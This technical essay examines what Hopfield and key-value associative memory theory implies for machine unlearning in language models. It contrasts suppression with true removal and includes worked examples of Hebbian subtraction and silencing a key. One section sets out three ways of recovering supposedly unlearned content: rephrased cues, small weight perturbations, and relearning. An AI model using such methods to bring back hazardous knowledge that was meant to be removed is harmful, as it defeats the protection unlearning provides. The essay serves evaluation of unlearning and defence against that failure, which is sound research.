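# What associative memory theory implies for removing knowledge from trained neural networks

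## Associative memories, unlearning and the question of recovery

An associative memory is a network that stores many items in one shared set of weights and returns a whole item when given part of it or a cue linked to it. The weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. The physicist John Hopfield gave the best-known version in 1982, and a large body of theory now describes how many items such a network can hold and how recall fails. Researchers in machine unlearning, a younger and more practical field, try to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge.

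Associative memory and unlearning research face the same problem when a network stores each item across many weights and uses each weight for many items, because no one can then delete an item by erasing a single location. An item may also stop appearing in the network's output while much of it remains in the weights, and it may later return. Theory can predict when this will happen in simple networks, but for language models researchers must largely find out by experiment, and theory helps mainly by suggesting what to test.

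### A network of eight units

A network of eight units, each in state +1 or −1, is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it has to store two patterns, A and B. Hopfield's rule sets the weight between each pair of units by adding 1 for every pattern in which the two units agree and subtracting 1 for every pattern in which they differ.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
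| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Weight to unit 1 | none | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Damaged cue | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a cue and updates its units one at a time. Each unit multiplies every other unit's state by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. The cue in the table is A with unit 1 flipped. Units 3, 6 and 8 each contribute +2 to unit 1 and the rest contribute nothing, so the total is +6 and unit 1 returns to +1. No other unit changes, so the network has recovered A.

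The weight between units 1 and 2 is zero because pattern A contributed +1 and pattern B contributed −1. This is a minimal example of distributed storage, and nobody could read either pattern from that weight alone. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, a textbook chapter on Hopfield networks, makes the same point about large networks, where a memory appears only in the combined effect of many connections.

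The total of +6 also combines two parts, +7 from pattern A (one from each of the other units) and −1 from pattern B. This disturbance from other stored items is called crosstalk. One extra pattern does no harm here, but crosstalk grows with the load α, the number of stored items divided by the number of units. In a large network of random patterns, its variance is roughly α, on a scale where the wanted signal has strength 1. Dehghani warns that this estimate is too favourable, because units that go wrong add to the noise reaching all the others.

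Storage capacity is the largest load at which recall is still reliable (about 0.138 for random patterns in a large Hopfield network). The figure depends on whether "reliable" means that every unit of every pattern is exactly right or that a typical damaged cue leads to a state close to its pattern.

Well below capacity, a network can recall a pattern from a badly corrupted version. Dehghani simulated a network of 400 units storing 18 patterns, a load of 0.045, and flipped 28% of the units in one pattern. The network restored it completely. The basin of attraction of an item is the set of starting states from which the network settles on that item. Its size depends on the other stored patterns and the update rule as well as on the item itself. Spurious states, which match no stored item, also have basins. For example, a network can settle on a blend of three patterns in which each unit takes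 the value it has in at least two of them.

### Why parts of a transformer resemble associative memories

Language models use a different design, the transformer, which alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost exactly the form of an older kind of memory network, which stores vectors called values, each under a cue vector called a key. The layer scores how well its input matches each key and outputs the sum of the values weighted by those scores. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key picks out a pattern in the preceding text and that its value encodes which words tend to follow. According to *The AI Hippocampus*,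 a survey of memory in language models by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), the 2020 experiments supported this conjecture and showed that the keys correlated with patterns that people could recognise.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) gives a more general argument for the comparison. It shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, is equivalent to a key-value memory that training fills with entries built from its examples.

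The most direct model of factual recall comes from Nichani, Lee and Bietti's *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). They treat a fact as a link from a subject and a relation to an answer, for example from George Washington and "birth year" to 1732, and build a weight matrix by adding one term per link. They prove that the number of links such a matrix can hold grows nearly in proportion to its number of weights. This capacity requires the keys, the vectors that represent the inputs, to overlap. A *d* × *d* matrix could hold only *d* links if its keys were at right angles to one another, but can hold close to *d*² with random overlapping keys. Key overlap, the inner product of two normalised keys, also determines how much a change made for one fact disturbs another.

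Nichani and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer of this kind can answer every question in a synthetic test of factual recall if either its attention layer or its feed-forward layer has enough weights. This shows what small networks with random keys can do, but it does not establish that a large model trained on ordinary text stores its facts in the same way. The evidence on that question is mixed. Jia and colleagues discuss the feed-forward account alongside work that gives attention the larger role and studies that trace facts through "circuits" running across many layers. In one such study, early feed-forward layers added information to the representation of the subject, and later attention layers extracted the answer. If recall generally works like this, an edit to one layer may leave usable traces of the fact in others.

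### What machine unlearning is for, and how developers attempt it

People want unlearning mainly for legal and safety reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have personal data erased, and publishers have sued over the use of their articles in training. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace much of the field's growth to such pressures. For safety, a developer may want a model that cannot help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A common test for this, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions written by experts. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) caution that WMDP measures whether a model can answer questions on hazardous subjects, not whether it can help to cause harm.

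A privacy request concerns particular training records, while a safety request concerns knowledge or a capability, whichever records it came from. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) treats these as separate problems. For both, most methods need examples: a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose influence should be kept. Assembling the forget set is difficult. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, give the case of a person who asks that a model stop reproducing a song, without knowing which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training corpus enable the model to reproduce it. They found that the choice of examples determines both what a method can unlearn and what else it damages.

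The main families of method work as follows.

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step raises the model's error on that text.
- Preference-style losses, of which negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the best known, push down the probability of the unwanted answer relative to the original model, and push less as that probability falls.
- Representation steering, as in representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), retrains some layers so that text from the forget set produces a fixed random vector inside the model, while text from the retain set produces the same internal activity as before.
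- Subtraction of a weight difference starts by training a copy of the model on the unwanted material; the developer then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights from the original model.
- Distillation trains a network to reproduce another network's outputs, here on the retained material but not on the content to be forgotten.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can quickly ruin a model's general performance. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. For the same reason, NPO pushes less strongly as the text to be forgotten becomes less probable.

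### Suppression, removal and the retrained reference

Suppression stops a model from producing content that its weights still hold, whereas removal leaves no information about that content in the weights. In the eight-unit network, an engineer could suppress A by leaving the weights alone and adding a filter that blanks the output whenever the network settles on A. A user would never see A again, but every weight would still include A's contribution. Removing A would mean changing the weights to those that B alone produces, in which the connection between units 1 and 2 is −1 instead of 0.

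Those weights are an example of a retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set, which is the usual standard for removal. Because training involves chance, two retraining runs give different weights. Xu and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as equality between two probability distributions over weights, the one that the unlearning procedure produces and the one that retraining produces. Agreement on a list of test prompts is not enough to meet this definition. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a looser version in *SoK*, a survey of both unlearning and the protection of data against being learned. For any region of weight space, the probability that one procedure produces weights in that region may be at most e^ε times the other's, plus a small constant ζ. Setting both ε and ζ to zero gives exact unlearning.

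Much of the literature uses a weaker standard. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, distinguish methods that aim to approximate the retrained model's weights from methods that aim only to approximate its behaviour. Ren and colleagues adopt a behavioural definition, in which the unlearned model's outputs should approximate those of the retrained one. Under that definition, a method that only adds instructions to the prompt can count as successful unlearning, even though it changes no weights and removes nothing from the model.

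The retrained reference is usually too expensive to build for a large language model. It also tests whether data has been removed, which doesn't guarantee that a fact has been. If the retained documents still support a fact, the retrained model will reproduce it. This matters less for a private address that appears in one file than for hazardous chemistry scattered through textbooks.

Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression, and argue that the methods often fail to do what was intended. Their main example is gradient ascent, which changes the weights and looks like training in reverse. No theorem guarantees that it undoes what training did, and the experiments they review suggest that it doesn't. In one, researchers compared a model's internal representations of three groups of questions about invented authors: those in the forget set, those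 in the retain set, and those the model had never seen. After unlearning, the representations of the retained and never-seen questions were still close together, while those of the forget-set questions had moved far away. If the model had really lost the material, its representations of the forget-set questions should have resembled those of the never-seen questions.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between suppressing behaviour and true forgetting, where the internal representation has weakened but some of the content may still be recoverable. A network can plausibly be in this state, and a single test of its answers will not reveal it.

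### Three routes back to the content

The obvious way to expose suppression is to try to recover the content. Testers can do this in three broad ways, and success means something different for each.

A tester can try another cue without changing the weights, by rephrasing the question, shortening it, or searching for extra text that draws out the answer. If an ordinary rephrasing recovers the answer, the content was clearly still there. Success with a powerful search is less conclusive, because Ren and colleagues report that input vectors tuned for the purpose can make a model produce text it never learned.

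Changing the weights slightly tests whether the content is still recoverable. Zhang and colleagues call unlearning shallow when it looks successful at the model's present weights but the content can be recovered from nearby weights. Such a change can be unintentional, as when quantisation rounds the weights to save memory and slightly alters a great many of them.

Experimenters most often try to recover forgotten knowledge by further training, or relearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compared several recovery methods and found only relearning reliable. Its results are also the easiest to misread, because any capable model can learn the content from the new training, even if it retained none of it. The useful measure is therefore savings, which is how much faster the model learns the content than a model that never had it. Xu and colleagues accordingly ask testers to apply the same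 relearning to the reference model, which was retrained without the content.

In each case, the strength of the evidence depends on how much information the tester supplies. If the new training data contain the answer, the model's ability to give it again proves little without a comparison. The answer must have come from the weights if the data contain nothing that bears on it and a model never trained on it still cannot produce it after being given the same data.

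### Two meanings of "basin"

The word "basin" has different meanings in the two literatures. For a Hopfield network, it is a region of network states, with the weights held fixed. In work on deep learning, it usually means a region of weight space within which the weights can change without much effect on performance.

A transformer has basins of attraction only by analogy. Hopfield's network updates its units repeatedly until nothing changes. With symmetric weights, a quantity called the energy never rises during these updates, so the network always settles. A transformer passes its input once through a fixed stack of different layers. Dehghani shows that one step of attention equals one update of a modern Hopfield network when the keys and values are both the stored patterns. But transformers generally learn separate keys and values, and they do not repeat the step to equilibrium. For an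 ordinary language model, the nearest thing to a basin of attraction is the set of prompts that lead to a given answer.

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, argues for a less strict definition, under which a system is an associative memory if it forms basins around its data, whether or not an energy function produces them. His evidence on text comes from language diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over many steps, so researchers can observe a damaged passage returning to its original. This is a good reason to drop the energy function from the definition. It is weaker support for calling a single-pass model an associative memory, because such a model has no settling process to observe.

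By contrast, researchers can measure weight-space basins directly in a transformer. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several models and re-ran standard tests. The scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, beyond which they collapsed. For one model with seven billion weights, they estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left its safety score intact at a given noise level. But when they searched for the most damaging direction, a short step along it destroyed every ability they tested. A suppressed fact might similarly survive random changes to the weights but not a well-chosen one, though their experiments did not look at unlearning.

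Researchers often judge whether two trained models share a weight-space basin by measuring the loss, the model's error, along a straight line between their weights. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on that line minus the average of the losses at its two ends. A barrier near zero suggests a shared basin. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that barriers are often low between models that branched from a common early checkpoint.

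Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, searched for straight and curved low-barrier paths between models unlearned from the same original, and often found them. Along one path between two RMU models, scores on the forget and retain sets barely changed, but a measure of privacy leakage, ideally zero, swung between −100 and +100. Two models can therefore lie in the same weight-space basin and give similar answers, yet differ greatly in what they reveal about their training data.

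## Subtracting a pattern from a Hopfield network

The learning rule of a Hopfield network is simple enough to reverse exactly. An engineer who knows a stored pattern can subtract it, leaving the network as it would be if it had never stored the pattern. If the subtraction is slightly incomplete or inaccurate, it suppresses the pattern instead of removing it.

### The energy of a stored pattern

For a network of *N* units with states *s*ᵢ = ±1, the rule from the eight-unit example sets the weight between units *i* and *j* to

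*J*ᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

where ξᵢ is the value of unit *i* in a pattern and the sum runs over all stored patterns. Dividing by *N* keeps the totals on a fixed scale. Physicists call the rule Hebbian, after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity changes the connections between neurons. The input to unit *i*, whose sign sets the unit's next state, is *h*ᵢ = Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ, summed over the other units.

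The energy of a state is

*E* = −½ Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ

summed over all *i* and *j* that differ. When unit *i* flips, only the terms containing *s*ᵢ change. Because the weights are symmetric, the energy changes by 2*s*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the state before the flip. A unit flips only if its state and its input have opposite signs, so the change is always negative. The network has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop. Dehghani notes that this proof covers only updates made one unit at a time. If all units update together, the network can alternate forever between two states.

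With Hebbian weights, the energy equals −(*N*/2) Σ *m*², apart from a constant, where *m* is the overlap between the current state and a stored pattern. It is 1 when they match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Each stored pattern therefore lies near the bottom of an energy valley, as does the same pattern with every sign reversed.

A stored pattern is stable if crosstalk does not outweigh the signal at any unit. The signal has strength 1 when the network is in that pattern. From a damaged cue, its strength falls to *m*, but it still pushes each unit toward its stored value, which gives the pattern a basin of attraction. Hopfield measured such basins in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), using a network of 30 units that stored five patterns. The network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when up to five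 units were changed, and about 20% of the time when twelve were changed.

### Subtracting the whole pattern

Since the weights are a sum, an engineer can delete a pattern by subtracting (1/*N*)ξᵢξⱼ from every weight. The resulting weights are exactly those of a network that stored only the other patterns, regardless of the order it learned them in, so the engineer gets the retrained reference without retraining. If the engineer subtracts A from the eight-unit network and then starts it in A, every unit receives an input with the opposite sign to its state. The first unit to update flips, and the network moves to B or B's mirror image, depending on which unit flipped first.

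Subtracting a pattern works only if the engineer has an exact copy of it. If 5% of the units in the copy are wrong, the subtraction still cancels the pattern's contribution to any weight between two correct units or two wrong ones. But the subtraction has the wrong sign for weights between a correct unit and a wrong one, so it doubles the pattern's contribution to those weights, which are about 9.5% of the total.

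The weights must also be free to take any value. Hopfield considered weights limited to whole numbers from −3 to 3. If a weight is already at 3, storing a pattern that should add 1 leaves it unchanged. Deleting the pattern then subtracts 1 and leaves the weight at 2, although it would be 3 in a network that never stored the pattern.

Finally, the learning rule must be additive, so that each pattern contributes the same amount whatever else the network stores. The more powerful pseudo-inverse rule corrects for overlaps between patterns, so each contribution depends on all the others. To delete a pattern under this rule, the engineer must subtract only its component orthogonal to all the retained patterns, which requires knowing those patterns.

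### Subtracting part of the pattern

If the engineer subtracts a fraction ε of the pattern's term, the signal at each unit falls to 1 − ε, but the crosstalk does not change because it comes from the other patterns. In the eight-unit network, the input supporting each unit of A becomes 7(1 − ε) − 1 on the original scale, so A remains stable until the engineer has subtracted six sevenths of its term.

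In a large network storing random patterns, crosstalk has a variance of about α, so the fraction of units that flip in one step is roughly Φ(−(1 − ε)/√α), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. At a load of α = 0.05 with half the pattern subtracted (ε = 0.5), the signal is 0.5, about 2.2 times the crosstalk's standard deviation of 0.22, and roughly 1.3% of the units flip. By this one-step estimate, the network still largely recalls the pattern.

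That estimate leaves out the extra noise from units that flip. The mean-field theory that Dehghani sets out includes it by multiplying the variance of the crosstalk by a factor *r*. With the signal reduced to 1 − ε, its equations become

*m* = erf((1 − ε)*m*/√(2α*r*))

*C* = √(2/(πα*r*)) exp(−(1 − ε)²*m*²/(2α*r*))

*r* = 1/(1 − *C*)²

where erf is the error function and *C* measures how readily units respond to a small change in input. The table gives the solutions for a very large network at a load of 0.05.

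| Fraction subtracted, ε | Signal in standard deviations of crosstalk | Units wrong after one step | Units wrong after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3% | recall fails |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 33% | recall fails |

Recall fails once ε passes about 0.35. Fewer than 1% of the units are wrong just before that point, but the pattern is no longer stable just after it, even though about 65% of its term is still in the weights. *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model* (2012) analyses a network where one pattern has a different weight from the rest. It likewise finds that the highest load at which the network can recall that pattern falls steadily as the pattern's weight falls. For a pattern at half weight, the equations above give a maximum load of about 0.027.

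Recall is therefore a poor measure of how much the engineer has removed. A better one, for anyone who has the pattern, is the average of ξᵢ*h*ᵢ over all units when the network is in that pattern. In a network of 1,000 units storing 50 random patterns, this average is close to 1 − ε, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. It is about 0.1 for a pattern that the engineer has 90% subtracted, and about 0 for one that the network never stored. This difference is easy to detect, even though the network can no longer hold the partly subtracted pattern when started in it. Subtracting too much makes the average negative, about −0.5 for ε = 1.5.

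Hopfield saw a similar gap between recall and recognition in 1982, when he stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units. None of the patterns was stable, but he could usually tell stored patterns from new ones by how fast the units began to change.

### What Hopfield meant by unlearning

The word "unlearning" entered this literature as the name for a way to improve a network's recall rather than remove knowledge. In *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) started a network in a random state, let it settle, and subtracted a small fraction of the Hebbian term for the state it reached. They then repeated the process from a new random state.

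Their main example had 32 units and five memories, and each trial subtracted 1% of a full Hebbian term (ε = 0.01). They defined the accessibility of a memory as the fraction of random starts that led to it. Before unlearning, the most accessible memory attracted about three times as many starts as the least accessible. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and also reduced the total accessibility of spurious states.

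The procedure evens out the memories because deep energy valleys tend to be wide. The network reaches a memory with a wide valley more often, so the procedure weakens that memory more often, until its valley shrinks. Hopfield and colleagues also tried two simpler changes, limiting the weights and adding a threshold, but neither helped as much. They suggested that those changes lacked this feedback. They also found that spurious states were especially sensitive to unlearning, partly, they thought, because these states are less stable than real memories. But too much unlearning destroyed the real memories as well. The network held only five memories, and two hundred trials at this strength subtract as much in total as storing two memories adds.

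In the same year, Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that the brain uses dream sleep to unlearn unwanted associations. Hopfield and colleagues had worked independently and said that higher brain function had not motivated their model. They took their results to show that the idea could work mathematically, which is a much weaker claim than that sleeping brains unlearn in this way.

### Dreaming rules

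Physicists now often call such procedures "dreaming". Dreaming lets the network hold more patterns, even though it subtracts from the weights, because it can reduce crosstalk by more than it reduces the signal.

Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, studied a version of unlearning that needs no random starts. It subtracts an estimate of how pairs of units would be correlated if strong random noise kept the network from settling into any memory. The setting ε controls how much to subtract, and γ is the inverse of the temperature, or noise level, assumed in the estimate. At ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, they calculate a capacity of about 0.272, compared with about 0.14 without unlearning. The best settings reach about 0.4, but capacity is sensitive to both ε and γ. These figures are estimates because the calculation assumes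 replica symmetry, which may fail at low temperatures.

An older, rougher formula that they review shows where the gain comes from. At a load of 0.2 with the same settings, the signal falls from 1 to about 0.67, but the standard deviation of the crosstalk falls further, from about 0.45 to 0.21. The ratio of signal to crosstalk therefore rises from 2.2 to 3.1. Subtracting part of one chosen pattern lowers this ratio for that pattern, because it reduces the signal and leaves the crosstalk unchanged.

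Dreaming can even restore memories that a network has lost. In *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026) simulated ordinary Hopfield networks loaded beyond capacity, which at first could recall none of their patterns. Dreaming made many of the patterns stable again. With enough dreaming, networks with loads up to about 0.8 could recall nearly all their patterns, allowing errors in at most 2% of each pattern's units. Earlier work that required perfect recall put the maximum load at about 0.59. Too much dreaming erased all the patterns.

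The dreaming phase uses only states that the network reaches by itself, and nobody shows it the stored patterns again. The information that made them stable must therefore already have been in the overloaded weights. Because the test starts the network in each pattern, it shows that the patterns were stable again, but not whether someone who didn't know them could have found them.

Dreaming also makes a later deletion harder. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018) found in *Dreaming neural networks* that removing spurious states alone eventually shrinks all the weights towards zero, so they combined removal with reinforcement of the stored patterns. As the amount of dreaming increases, their rule moves from the Hebbian weights to the pseudo-inverse weights, and capacity rises from about 0.14 towards 1, the theoretical maximum for symmetric networks. The weights also acquire terms that mix pairs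 of patterns, so subtracting one pattern's Hebbian term no longer produces the network that never learned that pattern.

### Gradient ascent as reversed learning

In a Hopfield network, gradient ascent on a pattern's energy is the same operation as Hebbian subtraction. Storing a pattern moves each weight in the direction that lowers the pattern's energy, and deleting it reverses that step. Because the energy is linear in the weights, its gradient doesn't depend on their current values, so deletion cancels the original step whatever the network has learned in between.

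A language model's loss is curved, so its slope depends on the current weights, and a step of gradient ascent need not undo a step of descent. For example, if a single weight *w* has loss ½(*w* − 1)² and starts at 0, one step of descent with a step size of 0.5 moves it to 0.5. The slope there is half as steep, so one step of ascent returns the weight only to 0.25. A second moves it past the starting point to −0.125, and further steps move it away without limit. Storing a pattern in a Hopfield network adds exactly one term, so the engineer knows to stop subtracting at ε = 1, but gradient ascent on a language model has no equivalent guide.

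In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tested the method on small image classifiers, comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either stayed close to the original model or badly damaged it. When the forget set was only ten random images, some runs came close to the retrained models, but choosing them required knowing the right learning rate and when to stop.

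They also question the aim of raising the error on the forget set. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on new data. By their bound, the chance that the two accuracies differ by at least ten percentage points is below one in 10,000 for 500 forgotten examples. An unlearned model that fails on those examples has therefore moved away from the retrained model it is meant to match.

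They proved a stronger result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. For certain sizes of forget set, combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can approximate the retrained model less well than leaving the original model alone. This happens when forgotten and retained examples support the same weight. Retraining without the forgotten examples barely changes that weight, because the retained ones still support it, but the combined method pushes it in the opposite direction.

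The 1983 procedure resembles gradient ascent less closely, because Hopfield and colleagues subtracted whatever states the network happened to reach, whereas gradient ascent targets examples that a developer has chosen. They found that modest unlearning improves recall of the stored memories, but given this difference, that is no evidence that gradient ascent will spare the retain set. Too much unlearning destroys all the memories, which is closer to what developers see when gradient ascent runs too long.

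### Patterns that share parts

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute much of this trouble to correlations between the forget and retain sets. According to *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in generative models, gradient ascent may delete retained knowledge if the gradient for the forget set has a large component along the gradient for the retain set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise identifies retained examples that correlate strongly with the forget set as the most vulnerable to damage.

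If two patterns stored in a Hopfield network have overlap *m*, each adds on average *m*² to the signal supporting the other. Deleting one exactly removes this extra support and leaves the retained pattern with its own signal of 1. Subtracting more than the deleted pattern's full term also reduces that signal, and this further damage is avoidable.

Overlap can also preserve content that the engineer meant to delete. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units, two of them unusually similar. Both were usually stable when they differed in 30 units, but they often merged into one stable state when they differed in only 10. If an engineer deletes one of two patterns that differ in 10 units, the remaining pattern still matches it in the other 90. Hopfield also described how a network can complete a partial pattern from the average correlations among its other memories. A network given a fragment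 of a deleted record could therefore produce a plausible reconstruction if similar records remain.

Mixture states are another possible route to the subtracted pattern. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) notes that a network can retrieve these blends just as it retrieves the patterns themselves. A majority mixture of three random patterns agrees with each of them on about 75% of its units. After partial subtraction of one pattern, the mixture can remain stable at a low load. It is a weaker route than the pattern itself because the signal on half of its units is only (1 − ε)/2. After exact deletion, the signal on those units is zero and no longer stabilizes the mixture.

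Mixtures matter more when patterns share components. Hopfield and colleagues described a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" and acquires the false memory "Walter, grey". Deleting "Walter, white" from such a network still leaves "Walter" stored with "black".

Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*. They simulated networks of 32,000 units and built every pattern by combining features from a common pool. When the networks stored few patterns, those patterns were stable. As the number grew, they became unstable and the features became stable instead. As it grew further, the stored patterns became stable again, and so did combinations of the same features that the network had never stored.

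The results of Kalaj and colleagues imply a limit to deletion, although they did not study it. Subtracting one pattern exactly from a network in this last phase removes everything the pattern contributed to the weights, leaving the same network as if the pattern had never been stored. That network can still recall the pattern by combining features learned from the others. A pattern that shared no features with the rest would be lost.

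## Deleting one fact from a key-value matrix

A Hopfield network completes a damaged pattern, whereas a model that answers questions must link a key, such as "Space Needle", to a separate value, such as "Seattle". The simplest network that does this is the linear associative memory, a single matrix of weights that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described in 1972. An engineer can delete a fact from the matrix with one subtraction, but two reasonable choices of what to subtract give different results whenever keys overlap.

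### Subtracting the write or silencing the cue

Each fact has a key *k* and a value *v*. The engineer stores it by adding the matrix *vk*ᵀ, whose entry in row *a* and column *b* is entry *a* of the value times entry *b* of the key. With all the facts stored, the weights are

*W* = Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ

To recall a fact, the engineer multiplies *W* by its key. If every key has length 1, the result for fact *j* is

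*Wk*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ + Σ (*k*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ)*v*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other facts. This sum is the crosstalk. Each of the other facts adds its own value, multiplied by the overlap between its key and the cue, so a fact whose key is at right angles to the cue adds nothing.

An engineer who knows both the key and the value can delete the fact by subtracting *vk*ᵀ, the matrix that was added to store it. As in a Hopfield network, this leaves exactly the weights that the matrix would have if the fact had never been stored.

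An engineer who knows only the key can instead require that the memory return zero for it. Many matrices would do so. The one closest to the original is

*W*′ = *W* − (*Wk*)*k*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*)

The change, Δ, must cancel the current output, so Δ*k* = −*Wk*. Multiplying a vector by a matrix scales its length by at most the matrix's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The size of Δ is therefore at least the length of *Wk* divided by the length of *k*, and the formula above achieves that minimum.

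Silencing a cue in this way can damage other facts. Suppose a memory holds two facts whose unit keys overlap by 0.6. Subtracting the first write leaves the second fact at its full strength of 1, but silencing the first key reduces it to 0.64. The output at the first key included some of the second answer as crosstalk, and silencing the key removes that too.

Silencing a key also leaves a trace. If the original matrix was square and invertible, the silenced key is the only direction that the new matrix sends to zero. Anyone with the new weights can therefore calculate which key the engineer silenced, but not the value it used to return.

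### One answer under three phrasings

People can ask for the same fact in many ways, and a model may store the answer under a somewhat different key for each. Suppose a memory stores one answer under three unit keys, one per phrasing, and every pair of keys overlaps by 0.6. Each phrasing then recalls the answer with strength 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The table shows the strength that remains after various deletions.

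| Deletion | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Subtract the write for phrasing 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Silence phrasing 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Silence phrasing 1, then phrasing 2 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Subtract all three writes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting only the first write leaves the answer at 1.2 even for the first phrasing, because the other two writes still contribute to it. This is correct if the request was to remove one document, since a memory that never stored that document would also return 1.2, but not if the request was to remove the fact.

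Silencing the first phrasing looks like a complete success if only that phrasing is tested. The other two still recall the answer at a strength of 0.88, or 40% of the original. That may be enough for a language model to give the answer, because it chooses among competing answers and picks a weak one if nothing else scores higher.

Silencing the second phrasing as well disturbs the first deletion. The strength at the first phrasing falls to −0.53, which pushes the output away from the answer, while the third phrasing still recalls the answer at 0.35. To delete the answer completely, the engineer must silence all three keys together or subtract all three writes. Phrasings that were never stored can also recall the answer. For example, a fourth phrasing that has an overlap of 0.6 with each of the stored three recalls it at 1.8 before any deletion and at 0.48 after the engineer silences the first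 phrasing.

Some evidence suggests that transformers form overlapping keys of this kind. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examined the first feed-forward layer of a toy transformer trained on invented facts. Prompts that led to the same entity had similar keys and similar values, while a different fact had a clearly separate key and value. The paper showed this in two-dimensional plots but didn't measure the overlap, so the result can't be compared directly with the 0.6 in the example.

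### A memory with repeatable writes

Subtraction works well in practice if a system can recompute what it wrote to memory. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) adds a key-value memory to Kathleen, a small language model that reads text one byte at a time and has no attention layers. The memory is a vector with 2,048 entries. Circular convolution combines each key and value into a vector of the same length, and the memory is the sum of these vectors. Every byte has a fixed random vector, and the key at each position depends only on the last seven bytes of text.

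To test deletion, Fountzoulas hid five facts among random filler words. Each fact paired a six-byte key with a six-byte value, and the model had to reproduce the value when given the key. To erase a fact, Fountzoulas recomputed its writes from the original text and subtracted them. In texts of the length used in training, accuracy on the erased fact fell to 4.3%, where chance was 3.8%. Accuracy on the four retained facts was 84.1%, slightly above the 82.5% before deletion, as expected if removing a fact also removes its crosstalk. In texts four times as long, accuracy fell to 3.1% on the erased fact and stayed at 84.5% on the retained facts.

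He also tested the memory's output separately from the rest of the model, and accuracy on the erased fact was again at chance. This rules out the possibility that the memory still held the fact and another part of the model was overriding its output.

Erasing everything a key recalls would not delete just one fact, because Fountzoulas shows that, with keys of the type he uses, this weakens the whole memory equally. A later version of the memory also fades its existing contents slightly with each write, to stop clutter building up in long texts. Subtracting a fact's full write from that version would remove too much, so an engineer would first have to work out how much of it had faded.

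The result applies to facts that the model has just read and holds in a separate store. Kathleen's knowledge from training is stored in ordinary weights, which this method cannot edit.

### Why trained weights hold no such record

Gradient descent can produce the plain sum of writes, but only with an unusual loss. Nichani and colleagues show that a single step on a correlation loss, which rewards a large output in the direction of the right answer, gives exactly *W* = Σ *vk*ᵀ. The gradient of this loss, like that of a Hopfield network's energy, does not depend on the current weights, so no write affects any other.

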